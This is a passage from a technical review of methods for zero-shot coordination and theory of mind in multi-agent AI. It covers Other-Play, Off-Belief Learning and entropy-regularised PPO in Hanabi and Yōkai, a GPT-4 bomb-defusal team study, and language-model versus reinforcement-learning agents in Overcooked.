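where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling. In Hanabi, each agent sees its own random permutation of the colours in every training game, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. A code such as "red means discard your first card" then fails during training, and the agents have to find something else.

The clearest example is the lever game, in which two agents score only if they choose the same lever out of ten. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and one is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both can single out.

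In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of the Simplified Action Decoder from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable, Other-Play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Some conventions survived Other-Play; for example, the worst partner in one group used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are labelled.

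Other-Play also requires developers to know the symmetries in advance, and it gives an agent no special way to find out which convention a partner follows. Agents trained this way usually learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. In Hu and colleagues' 2021 tests, they averaged 22.81 points with another Other-Play agent, but only 4.05 with an agent that had learned to use colour hints.

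### Training with a population or with imitated humans

Another approach is to give the agent many partners to practise with. Fictitious Co-Play first trains a population of self-play agents with different random seeds and saves copies of each at several stages of training, so the population includes both beginners and experts. A final agent then learns to play well with all of them. Dizdarević and colleagues, in their Hanabi version, saved four copies from each of 36 runs, giving 144 partners.

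This works only if the partners differ in ways that matter for coordination. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested the method on a small grid where four agents must each reach a different goal, so there are 4! = 24 ways to assign agents to goals. Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 in self-play but only 236 in cross-play, and three other methods based on varied partners did worse.

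Kang and colleagues then trained partners that lost points for coming near certain states, which pushed them towards different ways of solving the task. An agent that practised with these partners scored 957 in cross-play. The agent also learned to predict its partners' actions, so greater variety among partners may not explain all of the improvement.

It makes sense for an agent that will play with people to train with a partner that behaves like a person. Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked in 2019, using a method called best response to behavioural cloning. In behavioural cloning, a network learns from recorded games to predict the next human move. An RL agent then trains with this clone as its partner. The clone is a model of human behaviour, but the finished agent doesn't consult it during a game.

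The scores of such agents depend heavily on how much human play is available. Dizdarević and colleagues tested them with human proxies, which are programs trained on human play to stand in for human partners. Their two-player Hanabi agent averaged 19.41 points when its clone had learned from the 1,858 games they released, and 22.59 when the clone had learned from their full set of about 101,000 games. The researchers also trained the proxies on the full set, which probably helped the second agent.

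### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning, from the 2021 paper by Hu and colleagues, uses no human data and doesn't need a list of symmetries. It separates two questions that self-play mixes together: what a partner's past moves reveal, and what the partner will do next. Training goes as follows:

1. The designer picks a reference policy π₀, usually one that chooses moves at random.
2. The agent forms a belief about the hidden state as if π₀ had taken all the past actions.
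3. For each possible move, it estimates the reward the team would get if everyone followed the new policy π₁ from then on. In this estimate, partners also interpret the move as if π₀ had made it.
4. The policy π₁ shifts towards the moves with the highest estimates, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until it settles.
5. The finished π₁, called level 1, becomes the reference policy for level 2, and so on.

If τ is the agent's history, the estimate in step 3 is

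Q(a | τ) = E[ return from taking a, then following π₁ ]

with the average taken over the hidden states that seem likely if π₀ produced τ. The policy then chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a | τ)/T), where a small T makes the best move almost certain.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or gain 1 point by leaving the game. Bob then either guesses the pet, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or gains 0.5 points by leaving.

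Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code. In about half of the runs "on" means cat, and in the rest it means dog, so pairs from different runs score either 10 or −10. At level 1 of Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. A guess would then earn him 0 on average, so he prefers to leave for 0.5. Alice's best option is to remove the barrier. The team loses 5 points for this, but Bob can then see the pet and guess correctly for 10, which leaves a total of 5. All runs found this solution.

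The separation between past and future matters here because, if Alice expected Bob's future moves to be random too, spending points on the barrier would be a waste, and she would take the single point. This happened with cognitive hierarchies, an older method in which each level learns the best response to the level below.

Hu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed T above 0, a given reference policy leads to exactly one new policy. The reference policy fixes the beliefs, so the last move has one solution, which in turn gives the second-to-last move one solution, and so on back to the start. The guarantee doesn't extend to games where players move at the same time, such as the lever game, unless the designer orders their moves.

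Hanabi is too large for an exact calculation, so the researchers trained a network to guess a player's hand from the history of the game. For each training step, they drew a possible hand from this network, simulated the partner's reply, and used the result to update the policy.

Level-1 agents read hints literally. In the red-hint example, a level-1 Ben learns only that his card is red. More than 60% of the cards that level-1 agents played were ones whose colour and rank they already knew, yet the policy averaged 20.92 points in self-play. When these agents choose hints, they do consider what their partner doesn't know and might do next, since a hint is useful only if it gives the partner new information.

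An agent begins to read its partner's intentions at level 2. It assumes that the partner chose a hint as a level-1 player would, to share useful facts, so it infers that a hinted card is more likely to be worth playing. If the partner avoids a move that looked good, the agent infers that the partner probably saw a reason against it. At each higher level, the agent interprets moves as if a player one level below had made them. The researchers compare this to the limited number of steps people take when they reason about each other.

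### The convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure how far play in Hanabi departs from what hints literally convey. For each card that a player plays, they compute the literal failure probability, which is the chance that the card doesn't fit on a stack, given only the content of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the observed failure rate:

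Convention gap = mean literal failure probability − observed failure rate

In the worked example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The unknown card could therefore be any of eight: one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two copies of the blue 4. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s can be played, so playing the card fails with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in such positions failed only 10% of the time, the gap between the calculated and actual failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

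Over many games, the gap approaches zero under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. In particular, the choice of one hint over another carries no extra information about the hidden cards.
- The player acts only on the record of the game, without chat or other outside information.

Fukushima and colleagues prove this, and in a simulation of about two million plays that met all three conditions, the gap was −0.01 points.

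In 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, the literal failure probability averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of plays failed, a gap of +26.2 points. The site's community publishes a set of conventions, so the gap may well be smaller among casual players. For pairs of rule-based programs, the gap was −0.6 points. Most of these programs were very cautious, and 82% of all their plays were certain to succeed.

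The Off-Belief Learning agents cover most of the range between these two results. The scores in the table come from Hu and colleagues, who reported four levels. The other columns come from self-play games that Fukushima and colleagues ran with the released agents.

| Level | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Literal failure probability | Observed failure rate | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
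| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | not reported | not reported | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier on the literal reading, yet they failed less often than level-1 agents. This is consistent with them inferring more and more from their partners' choices.

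The gap also varies with the partner. In an older set of games, people played with one of three programs. The gap was +24.1 and +20.2 points with the two programs that chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, and +6.2 points with the third, which gave informative hints without such a purpose. The cards people chose looked about equally risky in all three cases, but 34.4% of plays failed with the third program, compared with 14.4% and 17.6% with the others.

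If the shuffle was fair and the player had no outside information, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. It doesn't prove that the player understood this information, that the two shared a convention, or that either reasoned about the other. In one of Fukushima and colleagues' simulations, a program that simply plays hinted cards reached a gap of +15.5 points with a partner that hints playable cards.

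A larger gap doesn't mean better play either. The gap can be zero even when the partner's choices were informative, because a player who only plays safe cards has a gap of zero with any partner, and because differences can cancel out. For example, when a level-1 agent went first with a level-5 partner, the gap on its own plays was only +0.1 points overall, but −19.5 on cards that no hint had pointed to.

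Some separate evidence suggests that the human pairs used the extra information. If they had always played the card that looked safest on the literal reading, 15.6% of their plays would have failed instead of 5.3%.

### Is any of this theory of mind?

Under the functional definition, agents trained at the higher levels of Off-Belief Learning arguably have theory of mind, because they choose moves that fit what a partner probably meant. They also scored higher with an unfamiliar partner that imitated human play, averaging 16.76 points at level 4 compared with 13.56 at level 1.

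The resemblance is weaker if theory of mind requires a model of the partner. The belief network predicts the player's own cards and isn't trained to predict what the partner believes. It is also used only to train the policy. During a game, another network chooses a move directly from the history. The Bayesian Action Decoder is closer to explicit reasoning in this respect, because it updates its beliefs while it plays.

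All of these methods also fix in advance how the agent interprets every partner. Off-Belief Learning's average score fell from 15.99 points at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4 with an Other-Play agent that relied on rank hints, but rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with one that relied on colour hints. Deeper interpretation helped only when the partner behaved roughly as the agent assumed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture how people adapt to each other and form new conventions within a game.

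These agents do infer things from a partner's behaviour, but mostly by relying on a fixed assumption about how partners behave. They lack a good way to revise that assumption for their current partner.

### Near-perfect cross-play in Hanabi

Hanabi agents from separate training runs can coordinate without any of these methods. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used plain independent PPO and mainly changed one setting, increasing the small bonus that PPO usually includes for keeping the choice of moves random. After training, the agents always chose the most likely move, which removed the randomness.

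Their small example shows why this can help. Two players each choose A, B or C. They get 2 points if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Ordinary self-play settles on A or B, so agents from different runs often fail to match. But if the bonus keeps the partner close to random, A and B each earn only a third of a point on average, while C always earns 1, so every run comes to prefer C.

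Forkel and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, but only for an idealised learner with a separate setting for every possible history. Neural networks behaved much the same way in Hanabi. The bonus weight was 0.01 in the "small" columns and 0.05 in the "large" ones (0.08 with five players).

| Players | Self-play, small bonus | Cross-play, small bonus | Self-play, large bonus | Cross-play, large bonus |
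|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The five-player cross-play score rose to 23.59 with a different network design. In two-player games, plain PPO slightly outperformed the best Off-Belief Learning agents, which averaged 24.30 in cross-play.

When a PPO baseline in a comparison has poor cross-play, the cause may be a small randomness bonus, in which case the result is weak evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning. In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could keep improving as the bonus's weight was raised to 0.50, while the earlier studies they knew of had used at most 0.1.

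The Hanabi result also weakens cross-play as evidence of theory of mind. The agents have no explicit model of their partners and succeed because training gives them all compatible habits. Their scores don't show how well they would play with a person who has different habits.

The method has limits even when it pairs agents from separate training runs. In a version of the pet game where removing the barrier subtracts 8 points, the best solution that doesn't rely on a code earns 2 points. With a large bonus, Alice can't count on Bob to guess correctly even when he sees the pet, so she leaves and takes 1 point. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports tests in three other games. In two of them, self-play scores stayed above cross-play scores at every setting. In the third, a harder version of Overcooked, cross-play caught up only after self-play had become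 much worse.

### Belief tracking in Yōkai

In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) proposed another card game as a test because Hanabi no longer separates the best methods very well. In the version they used most, nine cards in three colours lie face down, and two players have to group them by colour. On each turn, a player secretly looks at two cards, moves one, and then either reveals a hint card or places one on the board. A hint may show several colours, and it doesn't have to be true.

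Players learn a lot from each other's moves. Suppose Ben remembers that a certain card is blue. Ana looks at that card and another one, then moves them together. Ben can conclude that the other card is probably blue too, even though he has never seen it.

A player can end the game instead of taking a turn. The team scores more for ending early, but only if the cards are already grouped correctly, so the players have to judge when they know enough to stop. Ruhdorfer and colleagues gave the agents a perfect memory of the cards they had seen, so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results.

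| Method | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Games ended early and won, self-play | Games ended early and won, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 89% | 18% |
| PPO with a large randomness bonus | 7.5 | 4.1 | 95% | 50% |
| Other-Play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 84% | 63% |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 53% |

Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7, but the sample is too small for more than a rough comparison.

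Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that the methods rank in the reverse of their Hanabi order. Other-Play clearly outscores Off-Belief Learning. It leads PPO with a large bonus by 0.7 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.8 on the PPO score, so the order of those two is uncertain.

Other-Play's performance also depended on which symmetries the researchers included. When they relabelled only the colours, as in Hanabi, its cross-play score fell to 2.1 because agents learned to collect certain colours in certain places. Preventing this required rotating the board as well. Without the memory aid, Other-Play scored 0, and a network with a stronger memory raised the score only to 0.3.

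All of these cross-play scores come from agents trained with the same code but different random seeds, whereas independent developers would also write different code. To test whether this matters, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yōkai with 22 variants of the code. They discarded the 11 that did poorly in self-play. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different ones. Changing the code therefore had little effect here, although the same team wrote all the variants and tested only one method in one game.

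To find out what the agents represent internally, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict each card's colour from the activity in an agent's memory. The probes did better than chance for every method when the agents played with familiar partners, but their accuracy fell with unfamiliar ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents' beliefs become less accessible when a partner behaves unexpectedly.

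Another possible explanation is that an unfamiliar partner puts the network into states where the same information is present in a different form, which probes trained only on self-play games might miss. The probes also tested only for the colours of the cards, so they can show that an agent has worked out where the blue cards are, but not whether it represents what its partner believes about them.

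## What did the 2023 bomb-defusal comparison find?

Researchers have to study a trained network's activity to learn what it represents about a partner, but they can ask a language model directly. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, Li, Chong and colleagues (2023) asked language-model agents what their teammates knew at different points in a simulated bomb-disposal mission. They also compared the agents' speed with that of agents trained on the mission by reinforcement learning.

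The comparison used two OpenAI models from March 2023, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 that the paper calls ChatGPT. Both models are now several generations old, so the scores show what was possible in 2023.

### The mission

Three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie search five connected rooms for five bombs. Each bomb has a sequence of coloured phases, and to defuse it the agents must apply wire cutters of the right colours in the right order. Two bombs have one phase, two have two and one has three. The team earns 10 points for each phase of a bomb it defuses, so the maximum score for all nine phases is 90.

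Alpha has red and green cutters, Bravo has green and blue, and Charlie has blue and red. In each round, an agent can move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb to learn its sequence, or use a cutter. It can also send a text message to both teammates. Each agent sees what is in its own room and where its teammates are, but it doesn't know what they have done or found unless they report it.

The mission requires less teamwork than one might expect from agents with different cutters. For any two colours, one agent has both cutters, so a single agent can always defuse a one-phase or two-phase bomb. A bomb can require two agents only if it has three phases, each a different colour. Messages also carry no penalty and reach everyone, so an agent that announces every discovery never has to work out what the others don't know. That approach would fail in Juneja and colleagues' household tasks, where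 agents can send only a few messages.

### What the models read and remembered

The simulation was built for RL agents, so Li and colleagues added a text interface based on fixed rules. It describes each agent's situation by filling in sentence templates and finds the chosen action by searching the model's reply for keywords such as "Move to Room 5". If the action breaks the simulation's rules, the interface sends the model a prewritten error message.

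Some of these messages suggest what the agent should do next. An agent that chooses a cutter of the wrong colour receives the bomb's sequence and an instruction to use another colour first. An agent that tries to use a cutter it doesn't have receives a suggestion to ask a teammate who has one. Some of the helpful behaviour in the transcripts may therefore have come from the scaffold.

Each agent's input included only the rules and the previous two rounds, because the researchers limited it to 4,096 tokens (word pieces). If Alpha inspected a bomb in round 3, the result was no longer in the input by round 6 unless an agent had repeated it.

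In one condition, GPT-4 also kept a written belief state. After each observation, the prompt asked the model to update a description of the situation, which then stayed in its history for later decisions. The researchers supplied the format and a first version, but no rules for updating it. The description covered:

- the current round, the team's score and what the agent could see
- which rooms were connected and where the teammates were
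- the location and sequence of each bomb, if known
- each agent's cutters and the available actions

For example, when Alpha inspected Bomb 1 and saw that it was red, the entry for its sequence changed from "unknown" to "red".

The belief state recorded the agent's own beliefs about the world (zero-order beliefs, in the terms of the chocolate story), not its teammates' beliefs. For example, it had an entry for Charlie's location but none for what Charlie believed about the bombs. Li and colleagues suggest adding entries for teammates' beliefs in future work.

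### How quickly the teams finished

A trial ended when the team had defused every bomb, when 30 rounds had passed, or when the agents got stuck repeating themselves. The researchers ran three trials for each language-model team. For comparison, they trained agents for 45 million steps with MAPPO, in which a critic helps train the actors. They also compared the language-model teams with a central planner, which controlled all three agents and had perfect information, and with a team that acted at random.

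| Team | Average score | Average rounds | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38 | 30.0 | not applicable |
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| MAPPO | 90 | 11.0 | not applicable |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | not applicable |

ChatGPT never finished the mission. Li and colleagues say it did better than random play, but the difference was only 5 points, and the random team's scores had a standard deviation of 14.7. With three trials, that is very weak evidence that ChatGPT was better.

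The belief state had a much clearer effect. GPT-4 finished more than twice as fast with it, and the 16-round difference is far larger than the spread between trials (standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 rounds).

Part of the improvement came from fewer invalid actions, such as moving to a room that wasn't adjacent. If each agent chose one action per round, the GPT-4 team chose about 85 actions per mission without the belief state, of which 24 were invalid, and about 37 with it, of which 5 were invalid. Valid actions also fell, from about 61 to 32, so the team was wasting fewer of those too. Li and colleagues describe agents without a belief state searching for bombs the team had already defused, or claiming to know the sequence of a bomb they had never inspected.

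The agents also organised themselves to some extent. In one mission, Alpha took the lead and gave the others tasks, although the rules didn't mention a leader. The researchers also saw agents share information, help each other and resolve conflicts. These observations come from reading transcripts, and the paper doesn't measure how often each behaviour occurred or how much time it saved.

### What the models said about their teammates' knowledge

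Each time an agent acted, the researchers asked it one of three kinds of questions about who knew the result. Introspection questions were about the agent's own knowledge, such as whether it knew a certain bomb's sequence. First-order questions asked whether a particular teammate knew it. Second-order questions asked whether that teammate was aware that the agent knew it.

Human annotators judged the answers using the full record of the mission. They considered whether the teammate had seen the event, had been in the room before, or had received a message about it. They discussed difficult cases to keep their decisions consistent.

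| Correct answers | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues see evidence of higher-order theory of mind in these results, though they also call the models' abilities limited. The percentages are hard to interpret, partly because the questions invite a yes or no, so a player who guessed would get about half of them right. ChatGPT's 11.6% on second-order questions is so far below this that it probably gave the same kind of wrong answer repeatedly. If so, a model with the opposite habit could have scored very well without any reasoning. The paper doesn't report how often the right answer was "yes", so readers can't tell how much better 69.4% is than the score from always giving the same answer.

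The teams also didn't answer the same questions, since each question depended on what the agents had just done. A team that made more mistakes could face more confusing situations. The annotators could see everything that had happened, while the agents could see only two rounds and, in one condition, their notes, so an agent might draw a sensible conclusion from what it remembered and still be wrong according to the full record.

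The correct answer can be ambiguous even in a simple case. After Alpha entered Room 5, the researchers asked whether Charlie knew what was in it. GPT-4 answered that Charlie had moved to Room 6 and knew only what Room 5 had contained before then. Li and colleagues count this as correct, and it accounts for both Charlie's location and earlier visit. But if nothing in Room 5 had changed since Charlie left, "yes" would also be a reasonable answer.

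The hardest case began with a failed move. Alpha told the team that it was going to Room 8, but it couldn't reach that room and stayed where it was. The researchers then asked Alpha, "Is Charlie aware that you know the contents of Room 8?" A full answer has several steps:

1. Alpha never reached Room 8, so it doesn't know what is there.
2. Charlie received Alpha's message and might assume that Alpha does know.
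3. Charlie can also see Alpha's location, and could work out from this that the move failed.

GPT-4 with a belief state got only part of this right. It answered that Charlie wasn't explicitly aware of Alpha's knowledge but might expect Alpha to learn the contents eventually because of the message. It didn't mention that Alpha had never arrived.

The question assumes something untrue, and the model's first mistake was to accept that Alpha knew the contents of the room. Li and colleagues present the case as a failure to reason about false beliefs, but this first mistake was about the agent's own knowledge and came before the model had to consider Charlie's beliefs. One agent's error can also spread, because a message about a move that never happened can give both teammates a false belief.

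### Did the models match the trained agents?

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 with a belief state performed comparably to MAPPO. They find this especially notable because the MAPPO agents had practised the mission for millions of steps and learned with the help of a central critic. The language-model agents had never trained on it, and each chose its actions from its own observations and messages. The result is good evidence that language models are flexible. In 2023, it was far from obvious that a model could read a page of rules and then finish such a mission almost as quickly as a team trained for it.

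The evidence that GPT-4 and MAPPO were equally good is weaker. Four of the six teams got the maximum score, so the score can't distinguish a team that needed 28 rounds from one that needed 6. Only the number of rounds can, and GPT-4's average of 12.3 comes from three trials. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 17 rounds, so GPT-4 could have been faster than MAPPO on average, or more than 50% slower.

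The two kinds of agent may not have faced equally difficult missions either. The researchers tested MAPPO on its own set of randomly generated environments. They report that MAPPO took 11.0 rounds and the planner took 6.0, both with a standard deviation of zero. The paper doesn't explain this lack of variation, which is surprising if the maps were random, because bombs should be further apart on some maps than on others.

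MAPPO's training also gave agents an extra point for each correct use of a cutter and took away a point if they made a bomb explode, so they didn't have to learn everything from the team's score. But the researchers used default settings chosen for the video game StarCraft, and better settings might have produced a faster team. The planner's 6.0 rounds don't show how much faster, because the planner didn't have to search for the bombs.

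The paper also describes a message channel for the language models but none for MAPPO, whose agents could see where their teammates were. If the MAPPO agents had no other way to communicate, they were the fastest team without perfect information even though they couldn't tell each other anything. They may have inferred something from their teammates' movements or learned an efficient way to divide up the rooms. Either way, a team can finish quickly without the explicit reasoning that the belief questions test.

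The comparison also doesn't show which kind of agent had better theory of mind, because nobody tested MAPPO for it. The MAPPO agents couldn't answer questions in English, but the researchers could have trained probes on the agents' networks, as Ruhdorfer and colleagues later did in Yōkai. They would have needed to probe for what a teammate knew as well as for where the bombs were.

Among the language models, belief accuracy and speed rose together. Li and colleagues attribute the better teamwork partly to improved theory of mind, but they didn't test this separately. The belief state also gave the agents a longer memory and repeated the room connections and cutter colours close to the point where the model had to choose an action. The researchers say the models often overlooked these facts when they appeared only in the rules at the start.

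The pattern of improvement is also consistent with the belief state serving as a memory aid. With it, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on introspection and 20 points on first-order questions, but only 5 points on second-order questions. Better notes about who was where would help an agent both answer first-order questions and plan its moves, so its answers and its planning could improve without one causing the other. One could test this by giving GPT-4 notes that contained only the map and the cutters. If it finished as quickly as it did with the full belief state, better tracking of teammates' knowledge could not be the main reason for the improvement.

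### Later results on the mission

A year later, several of the same researchers reused the mission in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024). They kept the rules and the mix of bombs but allowed up to 100 steps. They used a newer version of GPT-4, again with a belief state. This time, the RL agents could send messages too, as lists of 256 numbers.

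The aim was to train RL agents whose messages would make sense to people and language models. The researchers first recorded 50 missions played by GPT-4 teams. They then trained the RL agents to do two things at once, by minimising

L = L_RL + λ Σ [1 − cos(c, h)]

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, written as a loss. The vector c is the agent's message, and the vector h represents what a GPT-4 agent had written in the same situation. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the second term rewards agents for communicating as GPT-4 did. The weight λ, which was 10 in this mission, sets the strength of that reward.

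The researchers also tested mixed teams of two RL agents and one GPT-4 agent, in 24 missions for each combination.

| Team | Average steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 agents | 15.9 | 3.4 |
| Three RL agents trained on GPT-4's messages | 22.0 | 4.2 |
| Two of these RL agents and one GPT-4 agent | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| Two RL agents with their own message code and one GPT-4 agent | 20.3 | 9.1 |
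| Two RL agents without messages and one GPT-4 agent | 32.4 | 13.5 |

In 2024, GPT-4 was about six steps faster than the trained team, whereas MAPPO had been slightly faster in 2023. The main reason for the change is probably the choice of baseline. The new RL agents trained for 10 million steps instead of 45 million and used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm. MAPPO's 2023 average of 11.0 rounds is better than either 2024 result, although the tests may not have been equally difficult. The 2024 results therefore don't show that language models had overtaken reinforcement learning on this mission.

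The results for mixed teams give less support to the idea that understanding a teammate's messages matters most here. RL agents with their own code did about as well with GPT-4 as those trained on its messages. The difference of 2.9 steps in their favour is small compared with the variation between missions. Yet Li and colleagues describe the messages in the agents' own code as effectively random to GPT-4. Both groups were clearly faster than the agents without messages. Since GPT-4 couldn't understand the agents with their own code, their advantage presumably came from coordinating well with each other. The study didn't include questions about beliefs, so it can't settle what the 2023 accuracy scores meant.

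A separate study, *EgoSocialArena* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used a version of the mission to compare more models. Teams of three identical models played only ten rounds on each of five maps. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 50.3, GPT-4 Turbo 75.6 and GPT-4o 80.8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.8, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 96.3. Graduate students who played the same game scored 100.

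These scores show a large improvement within two years, but several are above 90, the maximum in the original 2023 study, so the bombs or the scoring must have been different. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored more in ten rounds than ChatGPT had in thirty, which suggests the maps were easier or the researchers rescaled the points. The best models are already close to the human score, so this version would probably be of little use for testing the models of late 2026.

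Hou and colleagues didn't run a trained agent on the mission or ask about teammates' beliefs during it. No published study appears to have repeated the full 2023 design on a newer model with both a trained baseline and belief questions.

Newer bomb-defusal benchmarks use different games. In *GPTNT* (2026), which is based on the video game Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes, one agent sees the bomb and the other has the defusal manual. *Sanzaru* (2026) divides the work among three agents. One has the manual but can't speak, another has the cutters but can't see, and the third can see and speak but can't hear. All three must work together to defuse a bomb, whereas in the 2023 mission one agent with the right cutters could defuse at least four of the five bombs alone.

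## How do language models and trained agents compare in Overcooked?

Overcooked distinguishes between good teams better than the bomb-defusal mission did, because a faster team can serve more soups in the 400 timesteps. Several research groups have tested language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents in the same five kitchens, sometimes as partners.

### Scores with copies of themselves

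Agashe and colleagues had four language models each play with a copy of itself. The strongest was the January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. The two trained baselines come from Carroll and colleagues' 2019 work. One learned through self-play with PPO, and the other through population-based training (PBT), in which a group of agents practise in random pairs and the more successful ones survive.

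| Layout | PPO self-play | PBT | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 198.8 | 216.9 | 173.3 | 160.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 167.2 | 190.1 | 260.0 | 166.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 190.8 | 173.8 | 140.0 | 66.7 |
| Forced Coordination | 151.9 | 169.5 | 180.0 | 120.0 |
| Counter Circuit | 122.3 | 140.1 | 160.0 | 160.0 |

GPT-4-turbo had the highest score in three of the five kitchens, but only its lead in Asymmetric Advantages was large. In Forced Coordination it beat PBT by about half a soup, roughly the margin of error on each score. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring it trailed the higher-scoring trained agent by 44 and 51 points, more than two soups per game.

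Averaged over the five kitchens, agents using GPT-4-turbo scored 182.7, compared with 178.1 for PBT and 166.2 for PPO. Agashe and colleagues write that these agents "outperform or match the overall performance of RL methods across all layouts", which is true of the average but not of every kitchen. Without Asymmetric Advantages, GPT-4-turbo's average falls to 163.3, below both baselines. Among the other language models, GPT-4o beat both baselines only in Counter Circuit, and GPT-3.5-turbo trailed them in every kitchen, with scores between 33 and 67.

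### Scores with human proxies

Agashe and colleagues also paired GPT-4-turbo with human proxies made by behavioural cloning. They compared it with three other agents: a behavioural clone, a PPO agent trained with such a clone, and Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), an RL method that prepares an agent for partners with their own preferences. Each cell gives the scores from the two starting positions.

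| Layout | Behavioural clone | PPO trained with a clone | HSP | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 103.5 / 110.0 | 156.4 / 163.9 | not reported | 160 / 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 136.5 / 137.5 | 72.6 / 178.8 | 300.3 / 217.1 | 180 / 200 |
| Coordination Ring | 59.0 / 70.0 | 126.4 / 129.8 | 160.0 / 160.6 | 160 / 140 |
| Forced Coordination | 20.5 / 31.0 | 58.9 / 76.9 | not reported | 120 / 80 |
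| Counter Circuit | 38.0 / 44.0 | 69.5 / 57.6 | 107.4 / 106.6 | 140 / 100 |

GPT-4-turbo scored higher than the PPO agent in nine of the ten positions, although the PPO agent, unlike GPT-4-turbo, had practised with a model of human play. GPT-4-turbo scored higher than HSP in one position, matched it in one and scored lower in four.

To save time and money, the researchers ran only one game per position with GPT-4-turbo. Each soup is worth 20 points, so the score of a single game is always a multiple of 20, and a difference of one soup means very little. HSP's 120-point lead in one position of Asymmetric Advantages and GPT-4-turbo's 70-point lead over the PPO agent in Counter Circuit are harder to attribute to chance.

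### High-level actions and helper code

An RL agent chooses every step, turn and interaction, while the language model in Agashe and colleagues' scaffold picks an action such as "place onion in c0", where c0 is a cooker. Helper code removes impossible actions from the list the model chooses from, then works out the moves needed to carry out its choice.

The model also receives a processed description of the kitchen, because language models have trouble reading positions off a grid. The code calculates how many steps each player is from every useful object and reports when one player is blocking the other's path. In one sample prompt, the model's character holds an onion. The nearest cooker is six steps away, but the partner, Bob, is blocking the path. Bob is right beside that cooker, and both players can reach a shared counter. These distances make passing the onion over the counter an obvious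 choice, which the model can find by comparing numbers, without inferring what Bob intends.

The prompt also lists conventions that the players "have agreed to follow". This may help the model in self-play, where both players receive the same list, but no such agreement exists with a human proxy.

After millions of training steps, a trained agent can navigate its kitchen well with a familiar partner. The helper code probably matters more when an unfamiliar partner stands somewhere unexpected, because the code can calculate a new route, while the trained agent may be in a situation it has never practised. A fairer test would train an RL agent to choose from the same high-level actions as the language model, with the same code to carry them out. None of the comparisons in this section did that.

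### ProAgent and its successors

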